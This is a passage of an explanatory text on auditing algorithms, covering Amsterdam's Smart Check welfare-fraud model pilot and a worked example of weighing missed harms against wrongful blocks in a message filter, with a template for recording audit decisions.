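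In 2023, the city ran nearly 1,600 real applications through the corrected model. The model flagged more people than caseworkers had and was no better at finding applications that deserved investigation. The bias had also changed direction. Dutch applicants were now more likely to be wrongly flagged than non-Dutch ones, and women were 22% more likely than men. Lighthouse Reports attributes the excess flags to a threshold that was too low. More than half of the training cases were labelled worth investigating, whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of people. A higher threshold would have reduced the flags, but the reversal of the bias is harder to explain.

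Chance may explain part of the reversal. Suppose the pilot included 800 men and 800 women, and the model wrongly flagged 10% of the men and 12.2% of the women, a rate 22% higher. The 95% confidence interval for the gap would run from about −0.9 to 5.3 percentage points. With a pilot of this size, the city could not have proved that the model was fair to women, and might not have been able to prove that it was unfair. Its project manager, Paul de Koning, similarly said that the city could not definitely say the model did not discriminate.

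De Koning's team wanted about another year to improve the model, but Rutger Groot Wassink, the official in charge of social affairs, stopped the pilot in November 2023. He later explained that it would have been very difficult to justify an algorithm with "enormous bias". The city estimated that it had spent about €500,000, plus €35,000 on the consultancy Deloitte. It went back to having caseworkers choose whom to investigate, although its own analysis had found that they wrongly flagged women and Dutch nationals more often than men and non-Dutch nationals. The city was therefore choosing between two biased procedures, though stopping the model may still have been right because it had not met its aims.

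The city had also consulted its Participation Council, a 15-member group that included benefit recipients and their advocates. The council persuaded the city to use fewer variables and leave out age. In March 2022, however, it called for an end to the project, arguing that the experiment affected citizens' fundamental rights and was disproportionate because only about 3% of applications were fraudulent. The city continued anyway. De Koning doubted that the whole council would ever have supported Smart Check. The council objected to profiling applicants at all, so adjusting error rates could not have resolved its objection.

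Because of data protection law, the city could not give the journalists individual applicants' records for their own audit. The journalists instead sent their tests to city officials, who ran them on the real data and returned totals. Lighthouse Reports' *The Limits of Ethical AI* describes this arrangement as the first of its kind, to the newsroom's knowledge. The arrangement protected applicants' privacy, but the journalists had to trust the city's figures, and the city could not fully reproduce some of its own earlier results.

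### Why a combined score hides the decision

Companies often merge several indicators into one score, which makes it easy to rank options. But the formula weights the indicators even if no one deliberately chose the weights. Two common scores rank the three filters differently.

| Filter | Accuracy | Balanced accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Strict | 96.0% | 95.5% |
| Lenient | 98.3% | 89.3% |
| Retrained | 97.9% | 93.0% |

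Accuracy is the share of all messages that a filter handles correctly. A missed harm and a wrongful block lower it equally, so w is 1 and the lenient filter scores higher. Balanced accuracy averages the share of harmful messages that the filter catches and the share of harmless messages that it lets through. The test contains 99 times as many harmless messages as harmful ones, so one missed harm lowers balanced accuracy as much as 99 wrongful blocks, and the strict filter scores higher.

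An engineer who picks one of these formulas may not realise that it sets the weight given to a missed harm. Neither score ranks the retrained filter first, although that filter is the best choice for any w between about 6 and 28, and neither reflects the gap between the groups. An auditor who receives a combined score should ask for its components and work out the implied weight.

### What the written verdict must record

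The trace table records why the auditor chose each indicator and threshold. A decision between conflicting objectives needs its own entry, which might look like this for the messaging service.

| What to record | Example |
|---|---|
| Decision | Use the retrained filter |
| Options rejected | Strict: 14 fewer missed harms but 396 more wrongful blocks. Lenient: 99 fewer wrongful blocks but 16 more missed harms |
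| Priorities or weights | A gap of at most 2 points in wrongful-block rates, then as few missed harms as possible |
| Who decided | The board member responsible for safety, after hearing panels from both groups. Two members of group A's panel preferred the lenient filter |
| Who bears the cost | Recipients of the 14 harmful messages that the strict filter would have stopped, and senders of the 99 extra messages blocked in group A compared with the lenient filter |
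| What would reopen the decision | A filter that is better on one count and no worse on the others, a gap above 2 points in real use, or a doubling of the share of harmful messages |

Poretschkin and colleagues require a similar justification. If a remaining risk is acceptable but not negligible, the assessor has to examine whether a conflict with another dimension makes the risk unavoidable. If nobody can plausibly show this, the application should not count as trustworthy. Otherwise, the assessor has to explain why one dimension took priority, taking into account how much protection each needs. Somebody in the organisation must also have the authority to confirm the outcome and take responsibility for the remaining risks. The assessor still has to decide which risks are unacceptable, so the record should include that judgement too.

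If a company records the options it rejected, it can't present its choice as the only one possible. Amsterdam's record would have listed the caseworkers' procedure as an option with its own error rates, and readers could have seen which groups benefited when the city returned to it.

The conditions for reopening the decision should be specific enough for someone else to check. The City of Amsterdam stated in its public register entry for Smart Check that it would decide after the pilot whether the new way of working was better for residents, but supporters and critics could each have interpreted "better" in their own way. By contrast, the messaging service can calculate that if the share of harmful messages doubled, the strict filter would become the best choice once w exceeded about 14 instead of 28. A company that treats one missed harm as equal to 20 wrongful blocks would then have to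 change filters.
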